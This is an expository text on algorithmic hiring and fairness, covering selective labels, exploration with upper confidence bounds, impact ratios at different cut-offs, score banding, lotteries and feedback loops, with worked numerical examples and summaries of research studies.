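Even an unbiased label is missing for some applicants, because a firm that rejects someone at CV review never finds out how that person would have done at interview or in the job. Researchers call this selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, because judges chose them. The data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the same decisions that the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

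Vendors of hiring software often use recruiters' decisions in place of missing outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes some models that predict whether a recruiter chose to interview someone, and others that count every rejected applicant as a failure. Both approaches treat a recruiter's mistaken rejection as correct. Training only on people with real outcomes avoids this but causes a different problem.

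### Why underestimates last

Suppose a firm knows from long experience that it hires about 30% of the applicants it interviews who have a familiar background. It has interviewed only 19 people with an unfamiliar background and hired five, or 26%. If it now interviews only the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, and has enough familiar ones to fill its interviews, it will never interview anyone from the second group again.

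The true rate for that group could be 40%, in which case a sample of 19 would produce five or fewer hires about 16% of the time. The firm would then have shut out its best candidates because of bad luck in a small sample, and it would never discover the mistake from its later data.

The firm corrects an overestimate as it interviews more people from the group. If it had happened to hire ten of the 19, it would have interviewed many more people like them, and its estimate would have fallen towards 40%. The estimates that stay wrong are therefore mostly too low, and they mostly concern groups the firm knows little about.

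*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that there is no general limit to this kind of error, even if the population never changes. In its example, every applicant would succeed, but 90% have one characteristic and 10% have another. A model trained on everyone's outcomes would rate them all equally. A model that starts out slightly in favour of the 10% accepts only them, and they all succeed. Retraining on those results then pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards predicting that the other 90% will fail. The example is artificial, because the model has only one adjustable number and cannot predict that everyone will succeed.

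Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training the model against the worst outcomes that rejected applicants could plausibly have had. This limits the error, but the limit is tight only if someone already knows roughly how they would have done.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows that a whole labour market can exclude a group in the same way without any prejudice. In the paper's model, two groups are equally skilled. Employers hire one person each, share data about everyone hired so far, and always choose the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Employers use a separate prediction formula for each group, since the same reference letter or exam result may mean different things in different groups.

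If each employer sees one candidate from each group, an early underestimate of the minority group tends to correct itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough for the minority candidate to get the job. If there are many majority candidates for each minority one, at least one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate, and employers may never hire from the minority group again. The proof covers applicants described by a single characteristic and requires the number of majority candidates per employer to exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates for each minority one are enough.

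### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Choosing the candidate with the best estimate is called exploitation, because it uses what the firm already knows. Exploration means selecting some candidates whose quality is uncertain, to learn how good they are. Statisticians study this trade-off as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the decision-maker also has some information before each choice, such as an applicant's education and work history.

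A common solution is to rank candidates by an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good they could be:

score = estimate + c × standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate for people with the same characteristics, and it shrinks as the firm observes more outcomes. The number c sets how much the firm explores, and c = 0 means pure exploitation.

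Suppose a familiar candidate has an estimated chance of 0.30 ± 0.02 of getting the job if interviewed, and an unfamiliar one has 0.25 ± 0.10. The familiar candidate ranks higher on the estimates alone, but adding c times the uncertainty to each estimate, with c = 1, puts the unfamiliar candidate ahead by 0.35 to 0.32.

For a simple hiring rate, these standard errors correspond to about 525 earlier interviews with people like the familiar candidate and about 19 with people like the unfamiliar one. New outcomes would change the unfamiliar group's score as follows:

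| New outcomes for the unfamiliar group | Estimate | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| One interview, hired | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.390 |
| One interview, not hired | 0.237 | 0.096 | 0.333 |
| Two interviews, neither hired | 0.226 | 0.092 | 0.318 |

After one unsuccessful interview, the firm would still try another unfamiliar candidate. After two, the unfamiliar group's score falls just below 0.32 and the firm returns to familiar candidates. It learns almost nothing from another familiar candidate, because one more outcome would change its estimate for that group by little more than 0.001.

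This rule is the opposite of Smith and Winkler's advice to mark down noisy estimates, and of the pessimistic scoring that some developers use with reward models. Marking estimates down suits someone making a single choice, but an employer who will make thousands of similar choices can also learn from each one. The bonus makes sense if a mistake wastes one interview and the employer sees the result, but it would be reckless for an action that could do irreversible harm.

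Komiyama and Noda proved that an upper-confidence-bound rule prevents lasting exclusion in their model. Under this rule, the total skill lost through bad choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so quadrupling the number of hires roughly doubles the loss. If employers instead always hire the candidate with the highest predicted skill, and the minority is small, the expected loss grows almost in proportion to the number of hires.

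### A test on one firm's applications

Li and colleagues tested exploration on a Fortune 500 company's records of hiring for jobs in business, financial and data analysis. They released a first version of the study in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026. They removed campus recruitment, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings from 258,527 applications, which left 88,666 from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of these at CV review, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

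The researchers compared two models that estimated an applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed. Both started from the same data on 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and included race, ethnicity and gender as features. The supervised-learning model chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus (c = 1.96) to each estimate, which was larger for applicants whose combination of characteristics was rare in the training data. It had no instruction to favour any group.

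Each model then went through the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 in batches of 100, updating itself after each batch. It chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed.

| | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | 34% | – |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 34% | 10% |
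| Chosen by supervised learning | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 41% | 32% |
| Chosen with exploration | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 38% | 27% |

Out of 2,275 interviews, these shares correspond to about 214 Black and Hispanic applicants selected by the recruiters, 96 by the supervised model and 553 by the model with exploration. A firm that replaced its recruiters with the supervised model would hire a much larger share of the people it interviewed, but it would interview fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model's estimated yield was slightly lower than the supervised model's, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two over time.

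### Estimating outcomes for people without interviews

The demographic shares are direct counts, but the models' hiring yields are estimates, because many of the people the models chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues therefore faced the selective-labels problem themselves, and they dealt with it in three ways.

The simplest method was to compare only people the firm had interviewed. The researchers trained another model to predict recruiters' choices and used its score to represent recruiters' preferences. They then compared interviewees whom only one of two scores placed in the top half. The firm hired 16.6% of those whom only the exploring model placed there, compared with 6.3% of those whom only the recruiters' score did. When the supervised learning model was compared with the recruiters' score, the figures were 16.7% and 7.5%. Across all interviewees, the recruiters' score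 had a very weak, negative relationship with being hired.

This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, who may contribute most by rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview. The researchers therefore also estimated yields for the full pool by weighting the outcomes of interviewed applicants. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviewees counts as ten people. This method produced the 32% and 27% in the table.

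Weighting works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. They never met applicants at this stage, and the firm's software generally hid cover letters and CV formatting from them. But they could see which university an applicant had attended, while the models had only its rank and region.

The researchers tested whether recruiters could spot strengths or weaknesses that the data missed. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot such things, applicants passed by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those passed by lenient ones. They did not, which supports the weighting.

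Random assignment also made it possible to study borderline applicants, who get an interview only if they are assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, the firm hired an estimated 8.5% of those the exploring model scored highly and 6.3% of those it scored low. The standard errors are too large to conclude much about quality from this gap. Supervised learning has a much clearer effect on representation. Only 4.5% of borderline applicants with high supervised-learning scores were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those with low scores.

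The models do better than the recruiters under all three methods, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Among people who were interviewed, the firm hired about 18% of the supervised model's top quarter and 20% of the exploring model's, roughly twice the recruiters' average. The models might do better when choosing from the whole pool, where they select only the top 6%, but the evidence for this depends on the weighting.

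### What the study could not measure

The study used old records from one firm, which never ran either model. The study defined a candidate's quality as meeting that firm's own hiring standard and accepting its offer. If the interviewers were biased, exploration would add more of their biased labels without correcting the bias.

Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired and promotion records for 233. Hires who ranked higher on the recruiters' score were less likely to get a top rating. The exploring model's score had no clear relationship with top ratings, but hires who ranked higher on it were more likely to be promoted. This evidence is weak because the group is small and includes only people who had passed every earlier stage.

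There is also no evidence in the records that exploration helped the model learn to choose better candidates. Neither model improved noticeably over the 16 months of the test, partly because each could learn only from people it had chosen and the firm had interviewed. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five outcomes. Having so few outcomes kept its uncertainty high for longer. In live use, with more outcomes, it might have reduced its exploration bonuses sooner and chosen fewer people from unfamiliar groups.

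The evidence for faster learning comes from simulations. When the researchers made Black applicants steadily stronger until all of them would have got the job, the exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised one. When they made applicants from a minority group weaker, the exploring model selected far fewer of them, so the extra diversity is not guaranteed to last.

### Hiding group membership, and quotas

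The exploring model used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, so an employer who used it might break laws against treating people differently on those grounds. When Li and colleagues removed these features, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24.3% to about 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated yield fell only slightly.

The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so including race in the original version made each Asian applicant more similar to the others and reduced their bonus. With race removed, their less common educational and work backgrounds had more effect on the bonus. Removing a feature from an exploring model therefore changes which applicants it rates as unusual, as well as its predictions of who will succeed.

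The researchers also tried supervised learning with a quota, which made the people selected from each batch of 100 applicants match the applicant pool as closely as possible. The estimated yield dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to timing, because the quota takes about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether that batch contains several strong ones or none.

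That cannot explain the whole drop. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 19% of those selected under the quota. If the firm had hired none of them, and the other 81% had matched the supervised model's usual yield of 32%, the overall yield would still have been about 26%. The quota must also have led to worse choices among white and Asian applicants, probably because it fixed their numbers in every small batch too. The result is good evidence against rigid quotas in batches of 100, but a quota applied over several months could do much better.

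### Who bears the cost of exploration

An employer who adopted exploration to reduce one disparity could easily create another, because some applicants would lose interviews to less familiar ones. Based on the shares in the table, the exploring model would interview roughly 10.4% of Black and Hispanic applicants, 6.6% of white applicants and 4.2% of Asian applicants. The impact ratio for Asian applicants would be about 0.40, lower than the 0.60 for Black and Hispanic applicants under the recruiters. With group membership hidden, white applicants would have the lowest ratio, about 0.73.

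Exploration uses interview time, which at this firm means taking skilled staff away from other work. If the weighted estimates are right, 100 interviews would produce 27 hires with exploration and 32 with supervised learning. A firm that currently gets ten would still gain a lot from either model. People from unfamiliar groups also bear some risk, since more of them may prepare for interviews that don't end in an offer. The risk would be greater if a firm explored when making job offers, because somebody could leave a secure job for one that doesn't work out.

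A large employer can recover the cost of exploring by using what it learns on later applicants, but a small one that hires rarely cannot, and most of the benefit goes to other employers. Komiyama and Noda model employers that each hire only once and so have no reason to explore. They propose that the government pay each employer a subsidy equal to the uncertainty bonus of the person it hires. In one version, the subsidy stops once there is enough data about the minority group, so its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

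They also analyse the Rooney Rule, a policy from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. It costs the government nothing and prevents lasting exclusion in the model, although it works quickly only if interviews reveal a lot about candidates. But each employer in the model can interview only two people, so the rule often takes an interview place from a stronger majority candidate, even after employers have learned to judge both groups accurately. In a simulation, ending the rule after 100 hires led to fairer hiring and a smaller loss of skill than having no rule.

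### Whether employers use it

Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using bandit methods to choose applicants, and industry sources said their own products used supervised learning. Most vendors keep their methods private, so some use could have gone unnoticed.

*Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) proposes bandit algorithms for selection in several stages, such as CV review followed by interviews. One of them assigns extra reviews to applicants when it is unclear whether they belong above or below the cut-off. These reviews reduce uncertainty about a particular person, whereas the exploring model learns about a type of person. This proposal has also been tested only in simulations. Using admissions data from a large American doctoral programme in computer science, the algorithms made better choices than the existing process with the same resources, or similar choices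 with fewer.

Employers can also explore without an algorithm. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action can raise minority representation long after the policy ends. This may be because employers learned that they had been underestimating minority applicants, or because new employees referred people they knew.

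## Why stricter selection widens the gap between groups

Exploration changes which applicants a model ranks highly. The employer also decides how far down the ranking to hire, and that choice can widen or narrow the gap between groups even if the model stays the same. This choice matters when one group has lower scores on average or when the model measures one group less accurately.

### When one group scores slightly lower

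Suppose the scores of groups A and B are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for group A and −0.3 for group B. The difference could come from biased labels or a real difference in ability, and the arithmetic is the same either way. At a cut-off c, the selection rate is 1 − Φ(c) for group A and 1 − Φ(c + 0.3) for group B, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

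| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Difference (percentage points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 0.47 |

The model passes the 0.8 threshold in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) at the most lenient of these cut-offs and fails it at the other three. It fails when the employer selects fewer than about 59% of group A.

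The ratio falls because group B becomes scarcer relative to group A as scores rise. If the groups are equally large, there are exp(−0.3m − 0.045) people from group B for each person from group A at a score of m. That is 0.96 at a score of 0, 0.71 at 1 and 0.52 at 2.

The difference in selection rates in percentage points, by contrast, is largest near the middle of the distribution and shrinks at strict cut-offs, where almost nobody from either group is selected. A lenient cut-off can also look fairer than it is. At a cut-off of −1, the impact ratio is 0.90, but the model rejects 24% of group B and 16% of group A, so applicants from group B are about 1.5 times as likely to be rejected.

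An impact ratio measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at a stricter one. The models studied by Bommasani and colleagues selected the top 58% on average. In the example, with groups of equal size, selecting that share gives an impact ratio of 0.82, while selecting only the top fifth gives 0.66.

Personnel psychologists worked out this relationship long before employers used machine learning. *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) gives impact ratios for a wide range of selection rates and values of d, the gap between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. In the example above, d = 0.3.

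| d | 90% of majority selected | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

These are expected values, and results in a single round of hiring vary a lot. If 60 of 300 applicants belong to a minority and an employer selects 30 of the 300, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 24% of the time even when the groups' scores have identical distributions.

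Adding a second test on which the groups do equally well helps less than people tend to expect. If the first test has d = 1, the second has d = 0 and the two are uncorrelated, the combined score has d = 0.71 rather than 0.5, because averaging the tests halves the gap between the groups but also reduces the spread of scores within each group. Combining two tests can even produce a larger d than either has alone. For example, uncorrelated tests with d = 0.3 and d = 0.25 have a combined d of 0.39.

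### When a model measures one group less accurately

A gap can also appear when both groups are equally good and the scores are right on average. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A and 1.0 for group B. The error could be larger for group B if the employer has hired few people from that group or doesn't know their universities well.

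An employer who knows how noisy the scores are can pull each one towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Raw scores have a variance of 1.25 in group A and 2 in group B, so their reliabilities are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying each raw score by its group's reliability gives the best estimate of quality. These estimates have a standard deviation of 0.894 in group A and 0.707 in group B, so fewer people in group B have very high estimates.

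| Cut-off on best estimate | Raw score needed, A | Raw score needed, B | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 13.2% | 7.9% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.27% | 0.23% | 0.18 |

The best applicants in group B are disadvantaged most. With a cut-off of 1, an applicant with a true quality of 2 has a 93% chance of selection in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Average applicants, with a true quality of 0, have a slightly better chance in group B (2.3% against 0.6%), because the larger errors in that group are more likely to raise their scores above the cut-off.

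Ranking by raw score reverses the gap. At a raw cut-off of 2, the employer selects 3.7% of group A and 7.9% of group B, because large positive errors are more common in group B. The applicants selected from group B have a higher average score than those from group A (2.64 against 2.45) but a lower average quality (1.32 against 1.96).

If the groups are the same size, the employer can select the same total number of people either by choosing those with the best estimates or by choosing the same share of each group.

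| Ranking method | Group A selected | Group B selected | Average quality of everyone selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.52 |
| Equal selection rates | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Best estimate | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.63 |

Selecting on raw scores and selecting on best estimates both give an impact ratio of 0.47, but they disadvantage opposite groups. Selecting from each group at the same rate improves on raw scores and lowers average quality by less than 2% compared with best estimates. Requiring only an impact ratio of 0.8 would lower it by less than 1%.

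*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that if quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, equal selection rates always give better average quality than raw scores, except when the employer selects exactly half of all applicants and the two methods coincide. "Implicit variance" is the paper's term for a difference in accuracy that the employer doesn't know about. Equal rates can't give better average quality than best estimates, but *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on how much worse that quality can be.

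The result is weaker if quality differs between groups. The 2020 paper tested this on 384,977 results from an Indian entrance exam, treating each grade as true quality and adding artificial noise. Selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average grade of the selected candidates by up to about 30% when the noise was much larger for women. When the noise was similar for both sexes and few candidates were selected, equal rates lowered the average by about 2%, because more men had very high grades.

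The effect of selecting groups at equal rates also depends on later interviews. In a simulation, an accurate interview followed the first screening, and 10% of applicants finally got through. Equal rates at the first screening helped when the shortlist was below about 20% of applicants, and did slight harm, never more than 2%, when it was between 20% and 50%. With longer shortlists, equal rates could also make the final selection more unequal than selecting by raw scores did.

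Language models can add another kind of error. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented CVs, changing only the applicants' names. The summaries' average length and tone were almost the same for every group. The wording of the evaluations varied with the name, mostly at the extremes, but did not consistently favour any group. A strict cut-off selects from the extremes, so these errors could decide individual applications even when group averages look equal.

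### Adjusting scores or measuring better

An employer who wants either the best estimates or equal selection rates must treat the same raw score differently depending on the applicant's group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* explains that the Act also outlawed within-group norming, which compares applicants only with others in their own group.

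Adding bonus points to one group's scores, a similar adjustment, may not work because it can correct a difference in averages but not in spread. In the example with best estimates, the averages are already equal, and the impact ratio is still 0.18 at a cut-off of 2.

An employer can avoid these adjustments by measuring group B more accurately. Suppose everyone takes another test whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. With a cut-off of 2 on the best estimate, the impact ratio then rises from 0.18 to 0.84. The employer still has better information about group A, but the difference matters much less.

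The test helps only people who can take it. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), who study this problem for selective American colleges in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, cite a finding that for every ten poor students who get a college-ready score on the SAT or ACT, the main admissions tests, another five would get one but take neither test. If only two thirds of group B could take the additional test, the impact ratio at a cut-off of 2 would be 0.56, well above the 0.18 without the test. At a cut-off of 1, it would be 0.63, hardly better than the 0.60 without the test. If only half could take it, requiring the test would reduce the ratio at a cut-off of 1 to 0.47.

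Garg and colleagues prove that dropping a test can either raise or lower both the diversity and the average ability of admitted students, depending on access to the test and how informative the rest of the application is. Their simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin produced realistic examples of both outcomes. An employer who drops a test because it looks unfair could therefore make selection less fair, particularly if recruiters are left with a CV that they find easier to judge for applicants from familiar backgrounds.

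### Score banding

Another approach is score banding, which treats two scores as equal if measurement error could plausibly explain the difference between them. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg trace the idea to a 1991 proposal by Cascio and colleagues, who wanted a procedure that considered both the usefulness of a test and its adverse impact.

Igou (2018), in *Adverse Impact and Utility*, gives the usual formula for the width of a band:

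width = C × SD × √(1 − r) × √2

SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability of the test. SD × √(1 − r) is the typical error in one score, and √2 accounts for the errors in both scores being compared. C sets how much evidence of a difference the employer requires, and 1.96 is the conventional value for 95% confidence. With SD = 10 and r = 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide. If the top score is 95, the employer treats everyone who scored at least 87 as equal.

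With a fixed band, the employer hires everybody in the band before moving to the next one. A sliding band moves down each time the employer hires the person with the highest score. If the next-highest score is 93, the band then extends from 93 down to about 84.

An employer that uses banding still has to decide whom to choose within the band. If it chooses at random, the impact ratio is the same as if it had selected everyone above the bottom of the band. In the shifted-score example, choosing at random from everyone above 1 instead of everyone above 2 raises the ratio from 0.47 to 0.61, but lowers the average score of those chosen from group A from 2.37 to 1.53. If the errors are normally distributed, the employer loses about 36% of the expected gain in quality from selection. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to lower the cutoff until 59% of group A qualified and choose at random from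 everyone in both groups above that cutoff, which would lose about 73% of the gain.

Random choice within a band of reasonable width therefore leaves much of the gap in place. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) discusses a form of banding that considers criteria likely to increase diversity when choosing within the band. This can narrow the gap more, but if group membership is one of the criteria, it invites the same legal objection as adjusting scores by group.

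A language model would not necessarily make the choice neutrally. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of equally qualified candidates and found that the models chose women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, the models chose White applicants more often than Black applicants when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick one.

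The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding procedures are "fatally flawed logically" because they ignore large differences within a band but act on tiny differences at its edge. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that this is inconsistent but replies that many other ways of measuring people and making decisions, such as an ordinary pass mark, have the same problem.

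A more serious objection to banding is that an uncertain difference between two scores can still be informative. In the example with a band of 8.8 points, take two applicants at opposite ends of the band. If true scores (the averages applicants would get over many attempts) are normally distributed, the higher scorer has a 97% chance of having the higher true score. Treating the two as equal discards good evidence. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because even a true score is only a proxy for good work. If the test predicts performance poorly, banding loses little, but such a test is also of little use for choosing applicants.

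Gasperson, in *Corrections to Twenty Years of Banding*, follows a 1979 paper by Dudek and argues that the usual formula for the error is wrong. The formula also overlooks that extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when people retake a test.

### Lotteries among qualified applicants

Quantilisation uses an explicit lottery to limit the damage from a faulty proxy, but a lottery can also be a way to treat applicants fairly. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason why fairness requires giving somebody a good. An applicant's claim to a job could come from merit. If two people have equal claims to one job, Broome thinks that each should have an equal chance. He then argues that somebody with a slightly weaker claim should still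 have some chance.

This suggests a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If three applicants have claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their chances of getting one job are 45%, 40% and 15%. An employer would usually not know how strong each claim is and would have to estimate this with the same imperfect model.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one person needs a medicine to survive and another would only lose a finger without it, the second person should not win it. Jain and colleagues respond by proposing a partial lottery. With 100 places and 400 applicants, for example, the top 50 get places directly, the next 100 enter a lottery for the other 50, and the rest get no place.

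The loss of quality can be small. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss data, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so might most need help finding work. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% did stay unemployed that long. A partial lottery like the one above reduced this share by less than one percentage point.

Another version trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People got a place if every model put them in the top quarter, and others entered a lottery in which their chance depended on how many models chose them. For one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of the places, and the share fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. These results concern unemployment support, and an employer selecting only the top 1% might lose more.

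A strict ranking is partly arbitrary when equally accurate models would rank the same people differently. Jain and colleagues point to a widely used census dataset in which 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. No model can separate such people reliably, however precise its scores look. Rejected applicants may find a lottery arbitrary too, but it is openly random and gives people near the cut-off a chance. Human recruiters are also inconsistent, but their inconsistency is a poor substitute for a lottery because social biases can still concentrate rejections on the same groups.

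A lottery that barely reduces the quality of selection does little to narrow a gap between groups, though. In the shifted-score example with equally large groups, selecting the top quarter gives an impact ratio of 0.68. The partial lottery for 100 places raises it only to 0.70, because group B is under-represented both among those who get places directly and among those who enter the draw.

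## How repeated use reinforces bias

Cut-offs, score bands and lotteries determine who gets through one round of hiring. But most employers hire again, and the next model learns from records of the people they chose last time, who also judge the next applicants. A gap between groups can then stay the same, shrink or grow, even if the selection method stays the same.

### Reproducing a gap and enlarging it

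Suppose group B makes up 40% of this year's hires, so its odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. As an illustration only, let next year's odds equal this year's odds raised to the power a.

| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 47% | 40% | 29% |
| 3 | 49% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 11% |

The system reproduces the old gap when a = 1 and enlarges it when a = 1.5. In the second case, the losses grow each round because each round starts from a worse position. The first step, from 40% to 35%, could easily be mistaken for chance in a firm that hires 100 people a year. Nobody has measured the value of a in a real hiring system.

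The value of a depends on how sharply the system favours the option with more evidence behind it. If the evidence favours group A by 60 to 40, a system with a = 1 samples in proportion to the evidence and picks group B 40% of the time. With a = 10, it picks group B less than 2% of the time. As a grows without limit, the system approaches one that always takes the top-ranked option and so never picks group B.

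*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that contain no clue to whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. If two thirds of the labels say "nurse", the most accurate model labels every photograph "nurse". If users post those labels online and a developer collects them to train the next model, the "doctor" labels gradually disappear from the data. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the women as nurses would make more mistakes but keep the proportions stable.

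They also tested this on real photographs of activities such as cooking. In the activities they studied, about 70% of the people were labelled "female", but their first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. They then retrained it for 16 rounds on a growing dataset, with the current model labelling 80% of the new photographs. By the end, it predicted "female" 97% of the time. Most of the increase therefore came from the first training, and retraining on the model's own labels added only seven points.

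Taking the top answer does not always have such a large effect. In another experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and 90 rounds of retraining raised the share of "dog" predictions by only 0.8 percentage points. Some models that fit their training data very closely tend to reproduce its proportions when they are unsure, even though they always give their top answer. The model's overall accuracy rose during those 90 rounds because it had more data, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

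### When an employer retrains on its own selections

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study software that sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime, where the police then record more crime. They point out that hiring algorithms have the same structure, because these algorithms get feedback only on the people hired.

Their model is easy to apply to hiring. An urn contains one ball for each past good hire, coloured by group. The employer draws a ball at random, interviews someone from that group and puts the ball back. If the interview leads to a good hire, the employer adds another ball of the same colour.

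If both groups succeed equally often, the employer never learns this, and each group's long-run share depends on the starting numbers and on luck. When group A starts with six successes and group B with four, group B's final share averages 40%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With starting counts of 600 and 400, the standard deviation is only about 1.5 points. Early chance events therefore matter much more in a small firm or a new job category.

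If the groups differ even slightly, the urn eventually fills up with one colour. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the area with the higher rate ends up with all the police. In hiring, the same effect would exclude a group whose members succeed almost as often as everyone else.

This can take a very long time, though. If the groups start with equal numbers and the employer keeps all its records, the 11% group needs roughly 2,000 times its original number of successes before it outnumbers the other by two to one. If the employer uses only the latest round's successes, the odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each round and pass two to one after eight rounds. Discarding old records, which seems a sensible way to keep a model up to date, makes this kind of loop much faster.

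### When new hires join the hiring committee

The people a firm hires also become its interviewers and managers. Affinity bias is the tendency to favour people similar to oneself. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models what happens when each new hire joins the committee that judges the next one.

In the model, every applicant belongs to one of K groups, and each group has a fixed average value that nobody observes. The committee sees that value multiplied by a factor f(x), where x is the group's share of everyone hired so far, including the original committee. The factor never falls as x rises, so a group looks better as it becomes more common. Seeing how people perform after hiring does not correct the bias, because the same committee judges their performance.

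Suppose f(x) = x and two groups have true values of 0.4 and 0.6. If the weaker group makes up more than 60% of the committee, it looks like the better one. The committee then hires more people from that group, which makes the group look even better.

The upper-confidence-bound rule prevents lasting exclusion in Komiyama and Noda's model but can fail in this one. The observed values in this model are too low, and the rule's bonus only compensates for having few observations. Faw and colleagues prove that the total value lost can grow in proportion to the number of hires. In their simulations with these two groups, the rule sometimes favoured the weaker group even when the stronger one started with a majority.

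Correcting the scores is not easy either, even for an employer who knows f exactly. If a group makes up 1% of the committee and f(x) = x, the employer would have to multiply the group's scores by 100, which would also multiply their random error by 100.

Faw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the loss for any method that works reasonably well across all the cases they consider. When the groups' shortfalls are of similar size, the loss over n hires is at least of the order of

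f(c log K / K)⁻² × Σ (log n / Δᵢ)

where c is a constant, Δᵢ is how far group i falls short of the best group, and the sum covers every group except the best. Without affinity bias, f = 1 and only the usual sum remains. With f(x) = x, the extra factor grows roughly as (K / log K)², because each of many groups has only a small share of the committee and the signal about its quality is correspondingly faint. This limit applies even if the employer knows the bias exactly.

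The paper's own method nearly matches the limit without knowing f. In each round, it hires the same number of people from every remaining group in turn, then compares the groups' average scores. It drops any group that is clearly behind and repeats with a finer threshold and more hires. Equal hiring keeps the groups' shares nearly equal, so the bias affects them all about equally and mostly cancels out when the employer compares them.

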